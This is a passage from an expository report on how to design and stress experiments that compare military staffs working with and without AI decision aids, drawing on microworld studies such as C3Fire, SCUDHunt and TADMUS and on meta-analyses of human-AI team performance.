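- A microworld is a small, controlled simulation that reproduces selected characteristics of a real system. Its goals conflict, the situation changes even if the players do nothing, and they have to discover some of its workings by trial.
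- A scaled world keeps some of the working relationships within one particular system and drops the rest.
- A synthetic task environment starts from a particular job and can present many scenarios that call for the same mental work. Its designers care more about the task than about the equipment.
- A distillation is a simple game for studying a specific question. CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy, places distillations between "abstractions" such as chess and detailed "simulations" such as the Naval War College's Global War Game series.

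*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) notes that chess, poker and Go all abstract some concepts of command and control. But a chess player sees the whole board, and the pieces always go where the player sends them. A large wargame includes the uncertainty and friction that chess lacks, but is usually too expensive to play many times.

Psychologists developed microworlds in response to the same difficulty. Granlund, Granlund and Dahlbäck (2011), in *The Impact of GPS Support on the Performance of Municipal Crisis Management*, explain that field studies are too complex for researchers to find causes, while laboratory studies are too simple to be relevant. A microworld is meant to be complicated enough to make people think as they would at work, and small enough for an experimenter to control.

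### Physical and psychological fidelity

Physical fidelity is the degree to which a task looks, sounds and handles like the real one. A replica of an operations centre with the right consoles has high physical fidelity. Psychological fidelity is the degree to which a task requires the same mental work as the real one. A board with counters can have psychological fidelity if players must do such work, such as weighing doubtful reports or sharing out too few aircraft.

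Researchers who build synthetic tasks tend to think psychological fidelity matters more than physical fidelity. Whether a staff sends the fighter or the missile battery depends on what it believes about the vessel and hardly at all on the shape of the console. If a plain game calls for the same judgement as the job, a change that improves judgement in the game should also help on the job. Experimenters would learn very little from a perfect replica in which all the decisions were easy. Plain games also cost less to run, so experimenters can play more of them.

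This is a good argument about people, as long as the designers know which mental demands matter, but often they are running the experiment partly to find out. If they leave out retyping data between systems because they consider it a nuisance, they won't discover that the staff lost its time doing it.

The argument is weaker for software. An AI tool's performance depends on the format and volume of the files and messages it receives, and on the errors in them. A designer thinking about human players might dismiss these as surface detail. Some of the tools in DASH 2 failed to recognise oddly worded messages that an experienced officer might have understood easily. A test of people and software together therefore needs realistic data as well as realistic decisions.

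Evidence that a given task has the right kind of fidelity is often missing. Lawson, Britt and colleagues (2017), in *Computerized Tests of Team Performance and Crew Coordination Suitable for Military/Aviation Settings*, considered 57 candidate tests and judged seven most suitable for military research. Publications on the tests frequently gave no figures for reliability (the consistency of scores) or validity. In their overview, they credit only DuoWOMBAT with demonstrated reliability and validity, and it is the only one of the seven that doesn't focus on command and control.

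### Fighting fires in C3Fire

C3Fire is a microworld in which a team fights a simulated forest fire. *Using a Functional Simulation of Crisis Management to Test the C2 Agility* (Turcotte, Tremblay and colleagues, 2013) describes a version with a map of 60 by 60 squares. Fire spreads from square to square, faster downwind and at a speed that depends on the vegetation. The players direct firefighters, crews that cut firebreaks, water and fuel tankers, and search and rescue units. They see a fire only when a unit is close to it. The fire model is based on forest fire research, and the command arrangements are based on case studies of emergency coordination centres.

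C3Fire, a firefighting game, keeps the time pressure and uncertainty of the real task. It also keeps the players' dependence on one another, since a crew that runs out of water can do nothing until a tanker arrives. The fire may surprise commanders, but they don't face an enemy who hides from them or studies their plans. C3Conflict, a peacekeeping game that grew out of C3Fire, adds hostile forces and lets one player lead the insurgents.

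Granlund and colleagues used C3Fire to test an aid much simpler than AI. Swedish municipalities were spending heavily on information technology for crisis management, often without evidence of a benefit. The experimenters reproduced four features of a satellite-positioning display: each unit's position, its state, what it could see, and the wind. Each team had three people in a command post and three "ground chiefs", who each controlled three fire units. Some command posts saw the units' data live on a screen. The others had a paper map, which they updated from the ground chiefs' text messages. Every team played five 20-minute rounds and watched a replay after each. The experimenters measured performance by the area burned by the end of a round, whether it was forest, field or houses.

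Among 22 teams of university students, those with the display lost significantly less land to the fire, but the display made no overall difference among 18 teams of municipal professionals. The professionals who had it were slightly ahead in earlier rounds, but not in the fifth, which the experimenters considered the most important because each team had settled on a strategy by then. If they had tested only students, they might have recommended the display to Swedish municipalities.

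To explain the difference, Granlund and colleagues divided the professionals by occupation. In the fifth round with the display, command posts staffed entirely by the rescue service lost significantly less land than those that mixed rescue officers with other municipal staff. They conclude that the display helped only the rescue-service posts. This result is tentative, because the reported test has six degrees of freedom, which implies eight teams, and they had excluded an outlier. It still lends C3Fire some support, since professional emergency commanders should be better at it. But the rescue officers also shared the same training, which may have made it easier for them to work together.

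The game may have contributed to the result. Eighty-two per cent of the professionals never played computer games, and those with the display had to learn an extra piece of technology. Granlund and Granlund, in *GPS Impact on Performance, Response Time and Communication*, review three C3Fire studies with 48 teams in all and also find that the participants' background and the perceived complexity of the task affected the results.

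A controlled scenario can still give an unclear result. Turcotte and colleagues planted two confederates in every team, one to encourage it to reorganise when conditions changed and one to obstruct this. Each confederate played their part in a different scenario. The study also compared teams of four with teams of six. In preliminary results from 14 teams, neither team size nor the confederates' behaviour significantly affected how many burning squares the team extinguished or how long its units went without water or fuel. The teams differed widely, perhaps because they were free to divide the work as they liked.

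### Measuring agreement in SCUDHunt

SCUDHunt, the launcher game that Schaab and colleagues used, is based on the concept of Battleship, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Perla, Markowitz and colleagues designed it for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to study how a scattered team builds a common picture of events (*Gaming and Shared Situation Awareness*, 2000).

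Four players look for three missile launchers on a five-by-five grid. Each player controls different sensors, such as a satellite, a drone or a spy, and only that player sees their reports. The reports may be wrong, and the players have only a verbal description of each sensor's reliability. After each of five turns, every player names the squares they think are most likely to contain a launcher. The terrain is blank and the launchers never move.

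Earlier experimenters had often judged a team's awareness by its success in a larger game, which also depends on playing skill. Perla and colleagues avoided this by making the common picture the game's only objective. They defined shared awareness as the overlap between the players' pictures, and calculated it by dividing the total number of squares named by the number of different squares named. If four players all name the same three squares, the score is 12 ÷ 3 = 4, the maximum. If no two players name the same square, it is 12 ÷ 12 = 1.

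Six teams each played six games, one under each combination of three kinds of communication and the presence or absence of a shared display of all search results. The order of games followed a Latin square, in which each condition came first for one team, second for another, and so on, so that practice would not favour any one condition. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

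| Communication | Without shared display | With shared display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 2.43 |
| Text chat | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Voice | 2.40 | 2.59 |

Communication and the display both raised agreement significantly, while voice and text did not differ significantly. The display raised agreement by more than a full point among players who had no other contact, but by less than 0.2 among players who could already talk or type. Testing it only on isolated players would therefore greatly overstate its benefit to a connected staff. A test could overstate the benefit of an AI aid in the same way if the staff in the baseline run lacks tools that it normally has.

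Players can also agree on a square that has no launcher in it. Schaab and colleagues measured accuracy as well as agreement, using 28 pairs of college students. In half the pairs, the partners learned about each other's sensors as well as their own. In the other half, they went through the training on their own sensors twice. The cross-trained pairs found significantly more launchers in the second game, while the specialists agreed with each other significantly more. If the researchers had measured only agreement, they would have picked the training that led players to find fewer launchers.

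CNA helped the Naval War College use the game again in 2002 to compare command styles. Teams seemed to do better under close direction, but CNA doubted the reliability of the results because of technical and logistical difficulties.

### ARL Battlespace, a board game for training software

The US Army Research Laboratory built ARL Battlespace, a chess-like game, to develop AI decision aids. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) describes a land board with an air board laid over it. Designers can add more boards for other domains. Each player has a soldier, a tank, a truck, an aircraft and a flag, and a unit sees only one square beyond its own. Depending on the version, a team wins by capturing the enemy's flags or destroying all the enemy's ground units.

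The laboratory deliberately left out local terrain, realistic physics, and present-day equipment and doctrine. Another Army testbed includes roads, foliage and elevation, and suits tasks such as planning a platoon's route. Hung and colleagues argue that an AI learning there gets fewer chances to practise cooperation and deception than it would on a small board, because local terrain takes up so much of the problem.

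In a pilot experiment, five people played 20 games in rotating pairs against two opponents that moved at random. The laboratory counted how often people chose each action and built simple agents that chose actions with similar frequencies. In runs of 1,000 games, pairs of these agents beat random opponents 77 to 89 per cent of the time. They did better when their choices also depended on whether a friendly unit, an enemy or a flag was in view.

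Beating an opponent that moves at random is a weak test, and nobody in the pilot used an AI aid. Some of what the agents learned also reflected the rules of the game and would be of little use to a tank commander. In the game, a unit always does better to attack while advancing than to advance without attacking. Agents trained for the version in which a team must destroy the enemy did worse, partly because they fired more often and, from random starting positions, hit their own side.

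### What military experts will accept

Sonalysts, an American company with experience in simulation and training, planned a synthetic task environment for research on human-AI teams and modeled it on Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the forerunner of CJADC2. Before building it, the company asked 12 of its employees, all with military backgrounds and experience of command and control, whether tasks such as fighting forest fires or playing board games would seem relevant. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports their answers.

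The experts accepted analogous tasks as long as teams had to work through a lot of incoming data to reach complex decisions. They suggested wilderness or open-ocean search and rescue, civil emergency response, and a version of capture the flag in which a command element directs players in the field. Requiring the kind of coordination and decision-making expected in JADC2 scored an average of 4.50 out of 5, and varying the time pressure scored 4.33. Individual respondents asked for surprises, a mixture of meaningful and meaningless reports, and a way to control how much the players know, to imitate the fog of war.

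This is encouraging but weak evidence. The respondents worked for the company that wanted to build the testbed, and most of the specific suggestions came from one person each. Five of the 12 gave some version of "I don't know" when asked how JADC2 teams are structured. The respondents could judge whether a task resembled the command work they had done, but it was harder for them to judge whether it resembled the multi-domain work the testbed was supposed to represent.

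Sonalysts put similar questions to researchers who study human-AI teams, and 11 of the 19 it invited answered at least part of the survey. In the second report under the same title, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) report that opinions varied widely on whether the task must be "isomorphic with military operations", matching them part for part. The researchers also disagreed about whether it must be unclassified. Several asked for realism in their open-ended answers, however, and McCarthy and colleagues wonder whether respondents understood "isomorphic" differently. The researchers rated opportunities to practise and assess coordination highest among the task's features. One doubted that a general-purpose testbed was practical and preferred one for a specific context.

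Several also told Sonalysts that suitable testbeds already existed, so the company evaluated the alternatives. It identified five candidates in its third report under that title (2023).

### What goes missing

The experts' insistence on coordination suggests that the most serious omission is how one decision depends on another. If the staff sends its only fighter after the vessel, that fighter is not available for the next emergency. An exercise in matching weapons to targets, such as DASH 2, can end with a ranked list, before anyone has to find a tanker to refuel the fighter or explain to another commander why the fighter is gone.

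Good results on separate functions don't guarantee a good result on the whole sequence. If three tools used one after another are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time. Experimenters have to run the whole sequence to find out whether operators catch some of the mistakes between steps or trust a well-presented plan that rests on an earlier error.

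Unclassified stand-ins also tend to leave out messy data. SCUDHunt's sensors make mistakes, but each report concerns a known square and falls into one of three categories. Real reports can arrive late or in incompatible formats, and two sources may repeat the same original error. Tidy data can overstate an AI tool's performance because the tool receives only material it can read. GAO found that staff in real operations centres retype data between systems. Tidy data spares the staff in the baseline run this work, which can hide some of the tool's value.

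Invented data also reduces experts' advantage, as it did in DASH 3. An operator who knows a missile's real range by heart has to learn or look up a fictional one, while software can read either figure from a file.

Authority and consequence are the hardest to put into a game. A real battle manager may need a superior's permission to act, or an aircraft that belongs to another service, and must answer for a strike that kills the wrong people. Perla and colleagues were surprised at how quickly strangers became a close team in SCUDHunt. One player thought this was because they were not competing organisationally or politically. Staff officers from different services often are. Some Sonalysts respondents wanted pressure to win and decisions with meaningful consequences. A prize could add that pressure, but players may still approve a machine's suggestion more readily than they would in a real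 operation, because the worst outcome is a lost game.

### Why experimenters use small tasks anyway

Defenders of small tasks can accept most of these criticisms. Perla and colleagues argue that the emphasis on fidelity in complex games can make experiments hard to control or to focus on a specific question. In SCUDHunt, one of the six teams averaged less than 1.5 for agreement, while every other team averaged more than 2.2. With 36 games in a balanced order, the analysts could separate that team's weakness from the effect of the display. If they had tried the display only once, in a large wargame with that team, they might well have concluded that the display was useless.

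Other researchers can also repeat the experiment. Seven years after Perla and colleagues' study, Schaab and colleagues ran SCUDHunt with pairs instead of teams of four and found no significant difference between voice and text. Two small studies can't prove that voice and text work equally well, but hardly anyone would fund a second headquarters exercise to check such a detail.

Testing different kinds of players can show that a result holds for only one of them. C3Fire needs only ordinary computers, so Granlund and colleagues could take it to the emergency offices where their professionals worked. They found that the display helped the students but not the professionals. A classified exercise would have excluded the students and probably most of the municipal staff.

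Once a tool has shown a benefit on a small task, designers can also expand the task by putting back what they left out, one feature at a time. They can join two subfunctions, corrupt the data or build the same scenario at several levels of classification. If the benefit disappears when the data becomes messy, they know what to work on next.

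## Putting the scenario under stress

Designers also decide how hard a scenario should be and what makes it hard. The unfamiliar problems, new documents and one-hour limit in DASH 3 were much harder for people than for software. Contradictory reports or a convincing decoy could have been as hard for the software as for people.

### Seven kinds of stress

Stress here means anything a designer adds to a scenario to make the work harder. The table applies seven kinds of stress to the scenario of the fast vessel heading for a supply convoy. The last column is an inference from how people and current tools work, and a particular tool may behave differently.

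| Kind of stress | Example | Mainly burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The staff has 5 minutes to act, not 25 | People |
| Many simultaneous tasks | Six other emergencies arrive at the same time | People |
| Unfamiliar problem | The only unit within reach is a jamming team that nobody on the staff has used | People, if the tool has data on the team; otherwise both |
| Ambiguous or missing data | The vessel ignores radio calls and could be a smuggler or an attacker | Both |
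| Changing rules of engagement | Headquarters suddenly forbids firing near a neutral port | Software, if someone has to enter the new rule |
| Lost communications | A satellite link fails and the vessel's track stops updating | Both |
| Enemy deception | A decoy looks the same on radar as the vessel | Both |

Cutting the time limit from 25 minutes to 5 barely affects a tool that answers in ten seconds. But an officer who hears about a new rule can apply it at once, while the software may keep recommending shots the rule forbids until someone updates it. When communications fail, a tool on a distant server may become unavailable, and a local one may treat a ten-minute-old position as current.

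Stress placed only on the people still affects how they use the tool, because it leaves them less time to check its advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which reviews research relevant to ambulance crews, reports that acute stress can sharpen attention in people who feel able to cope, but tends to impair memory and organisation in those who don't. The same scenario might therefore help an experienced crew perform well and overwhelm a junior one.

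### The US Navy's TADMUS programme

In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. A congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress might have contributed, and the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers wanted to know how stress affects tactical decisions and how to reduce its harmful effects.

Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe pilot sessions with ten teams in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which officers direct a warship's defence. The researchers varied workload and ambiguity. They set the workload by the number of aircraft and ships on the display, and noted that the Persian Gulf often had 120 to 180 background contacts at once. They created ambiguity by giving friendly, neutral and hostile countries the same kinds of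 modern equipment, so identifying an aircraft's type did not reveal its side. Countries could also change sides, which made it uncertain whether the rules of engagement still applied. Typically, an aircraft approached, ignored warnings and eventually flew away.

Observers counted 148 errors. The most common was losing track of the overall tactical picture, which happened 33 times, including 18 in one of the five scenarios. Teams also seemed to improve from one scenario to the next, so a hard scenario at the end of a session could look easier than it was.

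The main test of a remedy came later, with a display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer described in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996). The display rearranged data the ship already had, for instance by drawing an aircraft's past height and distance as a picture, and left most of the judgement to the officers. It was not AI in the present sense. Such a display might help because, in earlier tests, officers under stress had confused track 7003 with track 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information.

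Eight expert teams each played four scenarios, two with the display and two without, in a balanced order. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, and took significantly more of the required defensive actions in time. The number of critical contacts they identified late in the scenario did not differ.

The comparison was careful, with experienced officers and their usual equipment as the baseline. But all four scenarios packed many ambiguous contacts into a short time, so the experiment could not show how much the display would help on a quiet watch. One clue is the late result, which Morrison and colleagues suggest may have arisen because the critical contacts were by then obvious without the display. If so, the display helped less as the problem became easier.

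One part of the display listed the evidence for and against treating an aircraft as a threat. Officers rated it highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, and found it most helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. A crew under a tight time limit might never look at the feature most likely to prevent a mistaken attack like the one by the USS *Vincennes*.

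### Advice under pressure

More recent experiments vary the pressure on people while software advises them. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants judged the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds per decision instead of 25. Making the software's reasoning more visible improved their accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter time limit.

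Part of the reason may be that people rely more on AI when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which time pressure raised the average weight that 28 participants gave to AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The change was small but statistically significant. *Offloading Score* (2026) takes the general effect as well established and uses it to validate a new measure of reliance on AI, by comparing programmers who had one hour for a task with others who had four.

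Three military or military-style experiments also varied the quality of the advice. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from 28 people who used simulated drones to find tornado survivors. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight, while the software alternated between good and poor route suggestions. Participants found 91 per cent of the survivors with four drones and 83 per cent with eight. The heavier workload did not significantly change their trust in the suggestions or how they responded to them. However, they checked 81 per cent of the sets of suggestions before deciding, and Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was too low to force a choice between checking and other work.

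Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each mission had five radar contacts, some of them decoys, and the software showed a confidence level that each was a real target. In two missions, fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them. Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the software was right or started out right, and 2.37 where it was wrong or started out wrong. Participants also identified targets more accurately when the advice was good. When the software's accuracy changed partway through a mission, trust did not change significantly.

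*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports an experiment with 17 Army aviators at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, the aviators handled four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Those who used the automation more scored higher but did not feel less busy. The aviators used the 70 per cent version about as much as the 90 per cent version. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch on the automation when they reported a higher workload. The trust they expressed in questionnaires did not predict how much they used it.

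These experiments are small, and a five-minute trial may be too short to learn how reliable a tool is. Still, they suggest that a crew given good advice at first may keep trusting the tool after its data has gone bad, especially if they are too busy to check. Testers cannot detect this problem if they always give the tool good data.

### Measuring whether the stress worked

Players may cope easily with a scenario that its designer meant to be stressful. Experimenters use four main kinds of evidence to check whether the scenario did stress the players, and each can miss something.

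The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Experimenters usually combine the six ratings into a weighted average. It is cheap and widely used, but people normally fill it in after a run, so a moderate score may hide a few minutes of extreme workload. The ratings can also fail to reflect a drop in performance. In the drone experiment, the score rose only from 50.6 to 57.3 with the heavier workload, just short of conventional statistical significance, although participants found significantly fewer survivors.

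A secondary task is a small extra job, such as acknowledging radio calls. If people do it worse as the main scenario gets harder, they probably have less attention to spare. But this measure can mislead if they decide to ignore the secondary task, or neglect the main task to keep up with it. Experimenters can also use a secondary task to add stress. The hostile fishing boats had this purpose, but they raised the NASA-TLX score significantly in only one of the two missions. Scielzo and Lin concluded that the boats might not have been demanding enough.

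Researchers can take physiological measures, such as heart rate and pupil size, throughout a run without interrupting the work. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to record an officer's pupils 250 times a second during the last phase of TADMUS, estimate changes in workload from them and compare these with where the officer was looking. But pupils also respond to light, and heart rate can rise with excitement or exertion. Equipment can also fail. The metal shell of the F-16 simulator interfered with Scielzo and Lin's wireless sensors, and they obtained usable heart data only from the pilots.

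A performance curve plots results against increasing load, for example with 5, 10, 15 and 20 contacts. If experimenters draw one curve with the tool and one without it, they can see where each begins to fall. The curve won't show how hard people are working to keep up before that point, and it takes many runs to draw. The load must be the only thing that changes. Hartzler and colleagues nearly doubled the search area along with the number of drones, but kept the number of survivors at 20, so the survivors were more thinly spread. That may explain the lower success rate better than mental overload does.

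Measuring both performance and reported workload helps show whether a time limit has put people under stress. If performance falls and reported workload rises, it probably has. If performance falls but people don't report a higher workload, the designer should look for another cause, such as missing information.

### One tool, two benefits

Suppose experimenters test a planning tool in a calm scenario and a stressful one, and measure the share of its plans that are viable. All the figures below are invented, although one of them, 48 per cent, matches the human score in DASH 3.

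| | Calm | Stressed | Change under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without AI | 80% | 48% | −32 points |
| Staff with AI | 85% | 82% | −3 points |
| Benefit of the AI | 5 points | 34 points | +29 points |

The AI's benefit grew from 5 points to 34 under stress. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the tool's effect depends on the level of stress. The benefit grew because the staff without AI lost 32 points while the staff with AI lost 3, not because the AI made better plans under stress.

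If experimenters run only the stressed scenario, they will measure a benefit of 34 points and cannot tell that it is 5 points without the stress. The average benefit depends on how often each condition occurs. If a proportion *s* of a staff's work is this stressful, the average is 5 + 29*s* points, which is about 8 points if a tenth of the work is stressful and 19.5 if half of it is.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people used a set of conflicting documents to make a decision about a civic problem and wrote an essay justifying it. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot from the start, while others could use it only in the last third of the time or not at all. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but with 30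 minutes they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents.

Early access to the chatbot appeared to help under the short time limit but hurt under the long one, which shows that a time limit can reverse the apparent value of an AI aid. A researcher who tested only one limit would have missed the reversal. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between conditions, so those ratings would not have revealed it either. The participants were writing essays, not directing forces, so the result doesn't establish when a military staff should turn on its AI tool.

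### The case for hard scenarios

The best argument for a hard scenario is that war is hard. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, by then commander of the squadron that writes the DASH scenarios, told Henley that the July 2026 scenario changed the rules during play because real wars do too. Armed forces are buying these tools largely for days when too much happens at once, so a tool that saves five minutes on a quiet day but fails in a crisis would be a poor purchase.

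Hard scenarios also make a benefit easier to detect. In the invented example, suppose each of the four groups produces 50 plans, all independent of one another. The standard error, a measure of how much chance typically moves a result, is about 8 points for the calm benefit and 9 for the stressed one. The 34-point stressed benefit would stand out clearly, but the 5-point calm benefit could easily be luck. Each group would need about 460 plans for the 5-point benefit to be twice its standard error.

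The objection is that some kinds of difficulty favour software whether or not they resemble war. A test that gives a crew a thick packet of new documents and very little time partly measures how fast the crew reads and how much it remembers. Zhi and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar documents to reduce the influence of participants' prior knowledge. That is sensible in a study of general reasoning, but in a military test it removes much of the reason for using experienced officers.

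The TADMUS researchers ran into this problem and changed their procedure. Hutchins and Kowalski pointed out that a ship's officers would normally have several weeks on the way to their station to study the threat and the rules of engagement. They decided to send the captain and tactical action officer the scenario material a week before the experiment, mainly for realism. The officers could still face a confusing attack with little time to respond, but they would not have to learn the basic facts during it.

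That distinction seems right, because a battle manager may well have five minutes to deal with a new enemy tactic but will rarely have five minutes to learn the range of the force's own missiles. Organisers can test people on unfamiliar multi-domain problems as long as they also include a condition in which the crew knows its equipment. Otherwise they can't tell whether the tool helps with multi-domain planning or just makes up for a lack of preparation.

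Very tight time limits can also deprive the operator of meaningful control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* cites an account in which such control requires time to engage with a system and enough understanding of the situation. If the operator has only a few seconds to approve a complicated plan, the experiment mostly measures the software's plan, even though a person gave the approval.

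### A set that tests the software too

No experiment could cover every combination. Seven kinds of stress, each either present or absent, make 128 conditions, or 256 with and without the AI. A smaller set can separate the difficulties that mainly affect people from those that mainly affect software:

1. a familiar mission with enough time and clean data;
2. a similar mission with less time and more simultaneous tasks;
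3. a similar mission with enough time but faulty data;
4. a similar mission with less time, more tasks and faulty data.

Staffs would play all four kinds of mission with and without the tool. The second would show whether it helps an overloaded crew. The third would show whether the software handles bad data and whether people catch its mistakes when they have time. The fourth matters most for safety, since people may be too busy to check the tool when it most needs checking. Organisers could then take the missions most relevant to the tool's intended use and add a change in the rules of engagement or a lost link.

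The test data should include several kinds of fault. With the fast vessel, a corrupted message might swap two coordinates and place the ship inland. Contradictory reports might give its speed as 40 knots and 12 knots. An out-of-range input might list a missile's range as 4,000 kilometres when the real figure is 400, or describe a type of vessel that the tool has no data on. A good tool would flag the problem, ask for confirmation or withhold a recommendation. Experimenters should record whether the software caught each fault, the operator caught it, or it got into the final plan. They should also count false alarms on clean data, because a tool that flags every report would catch every fault without helping operators tell good data from bad.

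Trust in the F-16 experiment depended heavily on how a mission began, so some runs should start with clean data and introduce a fault only after the tool has given several good answers. Neither the crew nor the developers should know when the fault is coming.

Adding faults to a scenario can be unfair to the AI tool, because a determined designer can make any tool fail by inventing a strange enough input. The faults should therefore come from records of real exercises and networks. The staff working without AI should receive the same bad data, because they might make the same mistakes, such as sending a fighter to look for a ship on dry land.

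## Comparing staffs with and without the AI

Giving both staffs the same data keeps one part of the comparison fair. Organisers also have to decide which conditions to compare, who uses the tool first and how many crews to recruit. The DASH 3 viability figures, for instance, compare software alone with people alone and leave out crews that used the software.

### People alone, AI alone, and people with AI

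A complete experiment tests people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI on the same kind of problem. Suppose that graders judge 50 per cent of plans viable when people work alone, 90 per cent when the AI works alone and 75 per cent when people use the AI. In this invented example, people do better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Result in the example |
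|---|---|---|
| People with the AI, against people alone | Does the tool help this staff? | Yes, by 25 points |
| The AI alone, against people alone | Which does the task better unaided? | The AI, by 40 points |
| People with the AI, against the AI alone | Do people improve on the software's plans? | No, they do 15 points worse |

The tool raised the staff's viability by half, but the tool did better alone than with the staff. Researchers call an improvement over people alone "augmentation", and use "synergy" for a team that does better than both people alone and the AI alone.

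Armed forces will often care most about whether the AI helps the staff, since a commander may have to approve a strike however well the software scores. But runs with the AI alone are also needed to show whether the staff's review improves the AI's plans, and they are easy to add because they need no crew.

A 15-point loss in average viability does not show that the staff should be removed, because that measure counts a wasted sortie and an attack on a neutral ship as one failed plan each. The staff may have spoiled several adequate plans but stopped the one that would have caused a disaster.

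### What researchers found when they measured all three

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments involved older kinds of AI, not generative models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

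The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One experiment included both cases. It used the same kind of participants for each task, and its software was right 73 per cent of the time on both. People identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly alone and 90 per cent with the software's help. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with help, which was less than the 73 per cent they would have scored by accepting every answer the software gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the software.

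The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost performance when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but showed a small gain, which could be due to chance, when people created something open-ended (*g* = 0.19). Matching a weapon to a target looks more like choosing among fixed options, and writing a course of action looks more like creating something. The same tool might therefore work better with a crew at some steps of the job than at others.

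Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind this analysis and found that participants typically came for a single session, had no practice trials, worked through about 30 cases and never learned which of their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with that kind of feedback. Synergy tended to be positive with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and negative without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its advice (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

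A lack of feedback is a plausible reason why people use AI badly in laboratories, but it is unproven because none of the experiments varied feedback alone. If it is right, a military test that gives a crew one afternoon with a new tool will underestimate what a practised crew could do. Crews in a simulation can also learn within minutes whether their plan worked, while staff in a real headquarters may wait days or never find out. Crews that learn in a simulator when to trust a tool may therefore have more trouble keeping that judgement up to date in a war.

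In October 2026 the 2024 team published a much larger follow-up, in which AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Much as before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although this finding is exploratory and could reflect other features of those experiments.

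The estimate for synergy comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers don't test the AI alone. The estimate for augmentation may be somewhat high, since smaller experiments reported larger benefits. The analysis also leaves out work that has not passed peer review, so it lags behind the newest models. Results vary so much between experiments that the averages can't predict how a particular staff will do with a particular tool. The averages are still a good reason for organisers to test the staff alone, the AI alone and the two together, because a staff can easily improve with a tool and still do worse than the tool would alone.

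### Why a team need not perform between its two parts

A team of people and software can score higher or lower than both the people alone and the software alone. Suppose that software identifies 80 of 100 vessels correctly, people identify 70, and for each vessel at least one of them is right. They then agree on the right answer for 50 vessels and disagree about the other 50. The team will score 100 if it always settles disagreements correctly and 50 if it always settles them wrongly.

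In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) used a simulated minefield to vary how a person and an AI worked together, while keeping the technical performance of each constant. A drone filmed the road ahead, the person or the AI classified the road as clear or not, and one of them picked the route for an uncrewed ground vehicle. The AI was faster, but its accuracy varied more with the terrain. In one arrangement, the person had to approve each of the AI's classifications, and became less demanding after every correct one and 20 per cent more demanding after the vehicle hit a mine. In another, the AI could overrule the person only when it was more confident by a margin of 10 per cent.

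The combined systems' journey times and numbers of mines hit did not fall between those of the human-only and AI-only systems. The arrangement, the environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects. Enlarging the map while keeping the same mine density greatly changed how well some arrangements did relative to others.

This simulation represented people as sets of rules, so it can't show how often real operators behave this way. It does show that "people with the AI" covers several conditions. A crew that must approve one plan, a crew that picks from twelve and a crew that can edit anything may get quite different results from identical software, so experimenters need to report which arrangement they tested.

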